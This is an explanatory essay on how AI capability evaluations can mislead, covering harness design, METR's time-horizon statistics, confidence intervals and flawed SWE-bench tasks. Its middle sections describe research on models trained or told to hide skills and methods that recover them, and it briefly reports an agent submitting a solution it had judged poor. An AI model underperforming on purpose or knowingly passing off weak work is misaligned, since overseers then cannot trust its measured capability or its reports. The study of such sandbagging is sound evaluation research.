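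A formatting problem can lower a model's score because a correct answer in the wrong form gets no credit. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading transcripts of tasks where one harness did far worse than another, and then rescored those runs.

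A prompt can also raise a score by supplying the capability being tested. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a model as having a capability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may ask it to answer as a professional translator would. Pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt would instead test whether the model can look words up.

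### Tools and memory

In tasks where a model acts over many steps, the harness controls which tools the model has and how much of their output it sees. Small details of the harness can greatly affect performance. When METR (2024) tested an existing open-source harness, performance was very poor until METR added its own handling of long outputs and a time limit on commands. Without these safeguards, a command that prints thousands of lines can fill the model's context window, and one that never finishes can stall the attempt.

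Epoch considers the harness the largest influence on scores in this kind of test, especially for weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Tools can also inflate a score, for instance when a model with a web browser finds the benchmark's answers online.

Memory becomes a problem when the record of an attempt outgrows the context window. For example, a model attacking a simulated network might find a password in step 3 and need it in step 40. If the harness makes room by deleting the oldest messages, the model loses the password and has to find it again or fail. If the harness uses compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary, the summary can keep the password.

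OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction as the interaction grew longer. OpenAI doesn't state the size of the improvement, but concludes that a harness without compaction would under-elicit certain models on such tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on ARC-AGI-3 suggests how large a memory effect can be, though on a very different task.

METR's elicitation guidelines list cases where a compaction summary leaves out something important or confuses the model. An evaluator who adds compaction should therefore read some of the summaries to check that it is working.

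### Retries and refusals

A harness should repeat a request that failed because of a server fault, since the failure has nothing to do with the model. But repeating a task the model failed gives it another chance to find the answer, so it would be misleading to compare a score that includes such retries with another model's score from a single attempt.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 60 of the other 80. Counting refusals as failures gives 60%, and leaving them out gives 75%. If the model would still solve the same 60 with its refusals removed, it would score between 60% and 80%. The 75% figure is a good estimate only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest, and they may well be harder.

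The 60% figure is right for what an ordinary user gets from the model as released, but it underestimates what an attacker could do after disabling the refusals, which METR's guidelines expect to take only a small amount of further training. OpenAI recommends that reports state how many samples refusals affected, which lets readers do the calculation themselves.

### Further training and the 2024 measurements

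Language models trained only to predict text are poor at following instructions and using tools. Developers correct this with post-training, the later training that turns such a model into a usable assistant. METR measured how much post-training improved GPT-4, and then how much further its own staff could improve it.

METR gave 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a server or answering research questions, to a series of agents with 500,000 tokens per task. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 version succeeded on 30% with the same simple harness, an improvement about as large as the one METR saw from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its most advanced harness. METR then added better tools and prompts. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the score only to 38%,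 which was not a statistically significant improvement over 30%.

The 5% is probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the raw model. But METR could fine-tune (train further on examples) only through OpenAI's public service, and full access to the weights might have given larger gains. Two open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. A careless choice of harness could therefore easily reduce performance, even though weeks of skilled work on a good one gained little that METR could measure.

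Unequal effort can also bias comparisons between models. METR worked mainly on its GPT-4 agents and reused those techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have overestimated the difference between the two models. The same error will be more serious if a developer spends a month tuning the harness for its own model and an afternoon tuning one for a competitor's.

### Claude Code and Codex against plainer harnesses

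By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their coding products than METR had into its harnesses. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's setup is "almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex", and that METR's time-horizon chart therefore misses much of the recent progress. A commenter replied that METR had tested both products.

METR's 2026 comparison is the best evidence on this dispute. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. METR then estimated a time horizon for each pairing and recalculated the estimates many times on random resamples of the results (bootstrapping).

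Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about the rate expected by chance. Codex beat METR's own harness, Triframe, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's smaller 2025 trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial products didn't win. Their users often check in during the work, but METR's tasks run without a human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, noted that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it used most of its limited queries in a script that didn't print the results.

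To check whether a shortage of tokens could explain the result, METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed. A better match of model and harness might still help. METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, the version built for Codex. It doubts that using this model would more than double the time horizon, but that still leaves room for a large gain. The lack of a significant difference between harnesses doesn't rule out a moderate advantage for either one.

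METR's results give no sign that the gap between evaluators' harnesses and the best available ones has grown since 2024. In 2024, METR's improvements added 8 points to a simple agent's score, and in 2026 it could detect no gain from the specialised products. The two comparisons were different and used different tasks, so they can't establish that the gap shrank. They also include no models from after 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a newer model can still score much lower in an unsuitable harness.

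A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* also argues that better harnesses bring only small gains, reasoning from how companies market their products. Developers advertise SWE-bench scores when they release a model, but the companies behind the coding products Claude Code and Cursor don't advertise them for their harnesses. If a better harness could raise those scores greatly, these companies would have a good reason to say so. Marketing is weak evidence, but the argument is consistent with METR's measurements.

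It also seems compatible with the differences of 11% and 15% that Epoch found on the same benchmark. Epoch compared harnesses in general, including ones that suited the model badly. A harness that loses information or mishandles a tool can lower a score by many points, while an elaborate harness may improve little on a simple loop that works. An evaluator with limited staff should therefore look for faults in the setup before building anything complicated.

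### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

An evaluator who has tried several elicitation methods can't normally know how much capability is still hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid capabilities deliberately, training each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, the good answers came from a model with 7 billion parameters and the poor ones from a model with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, using the model's score with the password as the measure of how much there was to recover.

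Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked well. On tasks that need long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, this took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program. When critiquing faulty code, the models stayed well below their performance with the password, even after training on good demonstrations. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but did not reach their full ability.

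Fine-tuning on one group of problems often unlocked others too, including skills behind a different password. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for its better attempts) still often recovered most of the skill. It failed when the model's initial answers were too poor. This limit is worrying for models that surpass human experts, because people may be unable to demonstrate what those models can do.

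Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared more methods in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. In one set of experiments they told models to underperform, which lowered Mistral-24B and Qwen3-32B to about 24% and 27% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also used models from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). Some had a password lock, and others had a "circuit-broken" one, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing.

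The table shows the accuracy after each method. "Prefill" means writing the start of the model's answer for it, and "five examples" means putting five solved questions in the prompt. "Noise" means adding small random changes to the model's weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small number of added weights.

| Method | Mistral-24B, told to underperform | Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | Mistral base model, password-locked | Mistral base model, circuit-broken |
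|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 31% | 68% | 57% | 61% |
| Five examples | 16% | 73% | 58% | 27% |
| Noise | 33% | 56% | 16% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 65% | 57% | 39% | 55% |
| Full fine-tuning | 68% | 64% | 28% | 58% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 71% | 70% | 52% | 57% |

The last row is the researchers' own method, which groups attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) whose activity tends to vary together. It then picks the heads that lose the most links to their group when the model underperforms, and trains small adjustments to them. The method was the most consistent of the six, but it requires access to the model's internals, and prefilling the answer did slightly better on both locked models.

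No elicitation method was best for every model. Putting five examples in the prompt gave the highest score for Qwen3-32B and the lowest for Mistral-24B, where it lowered performance. An evaluator who tried only that method would have found most of Qwen3-32B's hidden ability but none of Mistral-24B's. Results can also vary between runs of the same method. Full fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B averaged 64% over five trials, with a spread of 19 points either way.

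Fine-tuning did much worse on the password-locked model in the work of Niyigaba and colleagues than in that of Greenblatt and colleagues. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues trained on a small number of multiple-choice questions, the format for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples.

These results may carry over less well to capabilities that nobody hid on purpose, because a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover. The model certainly has the skill and has just practised it, and a single habit of answering badly may hide it on every task. Training on one group of problems restores performance on others, which supports the idea of a single habit. A skill that nobody hid may exist only as separate abilities that the model has never combined, or it may need a tool that fine-tuning can't supply. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards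 Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that when a hidden skill is easy to recover, a method's success is better evidence that the skill was poorly hidden than that the method is strong.

An artificial lock may also be harder to undo than an ordinary failure. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU models to keep answering badly even when the prompt contained a correctly solved example, a common elicitation method. An ordinary model has no such training, so a better prompt or a repaired harness may fix its failure. These experiments are more useful for finding elicitation methods that fail than for estimating how much an ordinary evaluation has missed. If a method can't recover a skill known to be present, there is little reason to trust a low score it produces elsewhere.

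### Tuning on the test

More elicitation effort isn't always safer, because an evaluator can also tune a setup to the test itself. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 100 questions and publishes the best score. Even if all ten prompts are equally good, with a 50% chance of success on each question, the scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

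If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value on average, which gives a published score of about 58%. The inflation is usually smaller, because the same questions tend to be hard under every prompt. But evaluators also change their prompts after reading the failures, which can increase the inflation. A hint like "check the log file for the date format" may help the model pass three tasks in the test and be useless everywhere else.

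Harness tuning matters most for claims about how the model will do on new tasks. If a tuned harness lets a model break into one system, that doesn't show that the model would succeed as often against others.

METR's guidelines suggest comparing scores on the tasks used for tuning with scores on tasks set aside. A much higher score on the tuning tasks is a warning sign, particularly if the failures also look different. Too much tuning can lower performance on new tasks, so METR recommends also trying a less specialised version of the agent. It describes these guidelines as informed guesses that it hasn't confirmed by experiment.

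### Splitting a 100-item test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets before starting. Its July 2026 guide suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The evaluator shouldn't look at the final set until tuning is over. A 100-item test could be divided into sets of 5, 70 and 25.

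The evaluator closely reads the model's answers to the 5 exploratory items to find obvious faults, such as empty replies or an answer format that the grader can't parse. The International Network also suggests using this set to check that the model performs roughly as its developer reports, but five items are too few to do this well. If a faulty provider lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 65%, the model will still get at least four of the five right about 43% of the time. The tuning set is large enough for a better check.

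Next, the evaluator compares prompts, tools and settings on the 70 tuning items and records every version, including the ones that failed. Suppose the best of six setups solves 46 of the 70, or 66%. The evaluator fixes that setup and runs it once on the remaining 25 items, and it solves 14, or 56%. The score to publish is 56%, because the 66% was used to choose the setup and so is likely too high.

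The 10-point drop isn't good evidence of overfitting by itself, since chance alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 11 points. The final score is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 10 points, compared with 5 if the evaluator had been able to use all 100 items:

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 25) ≈ 0.10

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 100) ≈ 0.05

Holding items back removes the bias that tuning introduces but makes the result less certain, considerably so on a small test. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning items usually matters more than their share. With 1,000 items, an evaluator could still explore with 5 and tune on 70, leaving 925 for a final score with a standard error below 2 points.

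Related tasks have to stay in the same set when tasks are divided between tuning and final evaluation. If 100 tasks come in 20 families of five near-copies, a random split will put members of the same family in both sets, and tuning on one copy will help with the others. It is better to assign whole families, with one for exploration, fourteen for tuning and five for the final evaluation.

Some faults appear only in the final run. METR's guidelines allow the evaluator to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a crashed run or a grader bug, and rerun those tasks. If the evaluator also rewrites the prompt because the model misunderstood a difficult question, the 25 items in that run become part of the tuning set, and the evaluator will need new items to get an unbiased score.

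## Too few tasks, too few runs and tests that are too easy

A final test of 25 items gives an imprecise score because of sampling noise. The model would have got a somewhat different score on 25 other items, or on another run of the same ones. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't solve two other problems. The tasks may not represent the domain the evaluator wants to describe, as when a spelling test contains only the names of animals. They may also be too easy, as when the best pupils all get full marks and the teacher can't tell which harder words they could have spelled.

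A confidence interval accounts only for sampling noise. If an evaluator repeated a test many times, each time with new tasks from the same source, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the model's true score on tasks from that source. So an interval can be narrow and still miss the value that someone wants to make a claim about. Evaluators short of money and staff end up with too few tasks, too few runs and tests that are too easy, because tasks are costly to build and check, and hard ones cost the most. METR's time horizon is the best-documented case.

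### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If a task has no successful attempt, a researcher usually estimates its length. The model then attempts each task six to eight times.

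METR (2026) sets out the statistics in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. For each model it fits a curve that gives the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the model's actual results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty near-copies don't dominate the fit.

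The same curve gives the horizon at 80% success:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two values imply a β of about 0.58, and on that curve the model would still succeed on a third of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon of nearly five hours is the point where it reaches 50%. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.

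METR gets its intervals by bootstrapping. It resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. For Opus 4.5, the middle 95% of the results ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main authors admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The intervals account for chance in which tasks and attempts METR sampled, but METR calculates them as if the human times were exact and the shape of the curve were correct.

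### Where the tasks run out

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. The upper end of the interval is nearly twice as long as the longest task, so it is an extrapolation beyond the data. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

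To locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs both shorter and longer tasks. If a model solved every task, the fit would have no best value for the horizon *h*, because a longer horizon would always match the results at least as well. If a model solves nearly every task, a few failures determine the estimate, and those failures may not be on long tasks.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. A steep curve makes failures on very easy tasks extremely improbable, so the curve fitted to the real data is flatter. With almost no very long tasks to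 constrain it, the flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

METR wrote "at least" 16 hours because it ran out of longer tasks, but the interval starts at 8.5 hours, so the data don't rule out a true horizon below 16.

METR enlarged the suite only in January 2026, but in its February progress report it already considered the new version nearly saturated. Other evaluators have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to the top of that task suite too, so the post gives only a rough range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. A wide range is sensible for a result near the ceiling, because a single number would suggest more precision than the test can provide.

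### New estimates for unchanged models

The January revision shows how much a model's horizon depends on the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models. The table gives some of these estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Change | Old suite | New suite |
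|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the old suite, the later version of GPT-4 appeared to have a horizon more than 50% longer than the earlier version's, but on the new suite the two horizons are practically equal. The apparent improvement was an artefact, so it would have been a mistake to attribute it to a change in OpenAI's training.

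Every new estimate in the table falls inside its old interval except the one for GPT-4 1106, which is 3.6 minutes against an old lower limit of 4.0. This is a weak check on the old intervals, because the two suites share 155 tasks, though not all in identical form. The revision reduced sampling noise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

METR moved to new evaluation software at the same time, but attributes only a small share of the changes to it. When it ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, the horizons were nearly the same. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case "the time horizon" now refers to a slightly different quantity. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 also changed, from 165 days to 131.

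In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Its formula had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat and lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Several other types of curve are also defensible, and METR found that the choice among them changes Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best one used the same slope for all models, apparently because there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each.

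A few tasks can also add hours to a horizon. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. The success rate on one of them rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that it had memorised them.

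### How long is a long task?

A time horizon in hours is only as reliable as the human completion times used to calculate it. METR has measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks in its current suite that take 8 hours or more. The old suite had measured times for 6 of 14 such tasks, so the January revision more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number with measured times. Measuring them is expensive because experts must be paid to spend whole days on a task, and some will fail.

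METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. With this much noise, the longest recorded times are likely to be too high, which would inflate the time horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR has little confidence in the exact size of the correction and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

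METR also ignores failed human attempts, which biases its horizons in the opposite direction. Someone who gives up after ten hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours. Their attempt is a censored observation, like a model's attempt that runs out of tokens. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR responds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Because the two corrections go in opposite directions and their sizes are uncertain, a reader can't simply adjust a published horizon up or down.

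The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation. If every task took twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double and the rate of growth would stay the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones is more serious, because the horizons of recent models depend mainly on long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error, which would occur if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

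### Tasks unlike the work

A thousand more tasks of the same kind would give narrow intervals, but only for that kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them. When METR applied its method to tasks that require operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a scarce resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a model that couldn't do the benchmark tasks would be unlikely to manage messier real ones. But he is right that we need separate evidence to infer that a model that succeeds on the benchmark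 can also do real tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents complete the company's real research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An average over such different work depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the sample contains.

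In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from the OpenAI data, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes from similar Google data. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster, by an estimate Naam cites. Even after a tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizons are still three or four times longer. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam compares the companies' data with extrapolations from a general capability index, not with horizons METR measured for the same models.

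METR has begun to address both the ceiling and the narrow range of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its newest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scores on these tasks can still rise a lot, but people have to grade them, which takes more of an evaluator's time.

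### More runs or more tasks

The standard error (SE) of a success rate *p*, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), assumes that the *n* results are independent. They often aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that questions often come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, and that the true standard error can be more than three times the simple one. For groups of equal size *m*, where ρ is the correlation between two results in the same group, the correction is

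clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Repeated runs on one task form such a group. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an evaluator has 30 tasks like these, runs each 8 times, and the model succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. Here ρ is 2/3, so the standard error is 7.7 points, not the 3.2 points that treating the 240 runs as independent would give. A single run per task would have given 9.1 points, so eight times the computation made the estimate only slightly more precise. One run on each of 240 different tasks would have reduced the error to 3.2 points.

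Comparing two models task by task can be more precise than comparing their total scores. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50. If we treat the scores as independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 7 points, and chance could easily explain it. But if both models solved the same 48 tasks, A alone solved 12, and B alone solved 2, the standard error of the difference is only 3.6 points. Miller recommends this paired analysis, which requires results for each task, not just the totals.

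The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the average can fail completely on small tests. It relies on the normal distribution, which approximates the spread of an average well only when there are enough observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, because the resulting error bars are usually too narrow. For example, if a model solved three of the five METR tasks of 16 hours or more, the normal 95% interval would run from 17% to 103%. If it solved all five, the standard error would be zero and the interval would shrink to exactly 100%, even though five successes can't prove that the model never fails. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives 22% to 88% for three out of five, which stays within the possible range.

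### Zero successes in 50 runs

The formula fails in the same way when a model never succeeds, which is a common result in tests for dangerous capabilities. As with retries, the chance of no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true success rate. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After zero successes in 50 runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%.

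If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, 50 runs give a 64% chance of seeing a success, so the evaluator would miss the capability 36% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would take 149 runs. If the model succeeded only once in a thousand runs on average, it would take about 3,000.

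The same arithmetic applies to rare failures. METR thinks that measuring a 99% time horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and 3/300 is 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to solve, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

The 3/*n* limit depends on the runs being independent. The 50 runs might be five attempts at each of ten tasks. If the model tends to solve a task always or never, the evaluator effectively has ten observations for a claim about other tasks of this kind, and the upper limit is 26%. If one broken tool stopped the model in all 50 runs, they count as a single observation about the tool.

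In Epoch AI's tests on open Erdős problems, Astra failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the problems. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate on those 56 was probably below 1.7%. But three failed attempts at a single problem only show that its success rate on that problem was probably below 63%.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested whether AI models help people without laboratory experience do practical virology. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. They attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that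 was not statistically significant.

These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few completions, a rough 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI either seriously hindering people or nearly tripling the completion rate. Even if AI really doubled the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the model gives no uplift, meaning no increase in what people can do.

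The workflow was also too hard to show much difference between the groups, because nearly everyone in both failed. METR's suite had the opposite problem. The individual tasks were more informative. The group with AI did better on four out of five, and the largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most probable, but the interval also includes the possibilities that AI had no effect or made success somewhat less likely.

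The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not reliably guide a novice through the whole workflow. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed to complete it, and even the upper end of a 95% interval for their success rate is about 13%. This conclusion applies to the models, novices and tasks in the trial, with the time and help it allowed. It doesn't extend to the models of late 2026, or to trained biologists, who might fail at different steps.

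## Broken tasks, faulty scoring and cheating

The usual formulas for sampling noise don't account for wrong pass or fail results. A task may be impossible to pass, or its scoring may accept work that doesn't solve it. Someone has to read tasks, answers and transcripts one at a time to find such faults, and many evaluators don't have the staff to do this.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that a model can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that an attempt passes if and only if it solved the task. Results understate capability when tasks are impossible or graders reject correct answers, and may overstate it when tasks allow shortcuts or graders accept wrong answers.

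### What a few broken tasks do to a score

Let *c* be the share of tasks a model really solves, *a* the chance that the scoring passes a correct solution, and *f* the chance that it passes an incorrect one. The expected score is

*S* = *a* × *c* + *f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose 10% of the tasks reject every correct solution and the scoring makes no other mistakes. Then *a* is 0.9, *f* is 0, and a perfect model scores 90%. A model that really solves 98% of the tasks scores 88.2%, and one that solves 90% scores 81%, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 7.2. The failure rates are more misleading, because the second model really fails five times as often as the first but fails only 1.6 times as often on the test (19% against 11.8%). If the scoring also passes 10% of incorrect solutions, the gap in scores shrinks further, to 6.4 points.

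Broken tasks account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken so that no model can pass them, a model that solves half of the other 90 fails 55 tasks, including the 10 broken ones. A model that solves 98% of the other 90 fails about 12, and 10 of those are broken. An auditor who starts from a strong model's failures will therefore find that many are broken tasks, but can't apply that rate to the whole benchmark.

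### Two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests written for the original human fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing the unfair ones.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's review of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that they flagged. The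 reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't. One test imported a function by the name the human programmer had given it, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for extra functionality. One task, for example, described a single bug but had tests for three. The last 7 had various other faults.

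OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests are less likely to reject correct fixes, but they may still accept wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed the tests without a correct fix on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

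Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. The two scores could differ widely. A model that passes 405 of the 500 problems scores 81%, but its score on the 418 problems without known flaws could be anywhere from 77%, if it passed all 82 flawed problems, to 97%, if it passed none of them.

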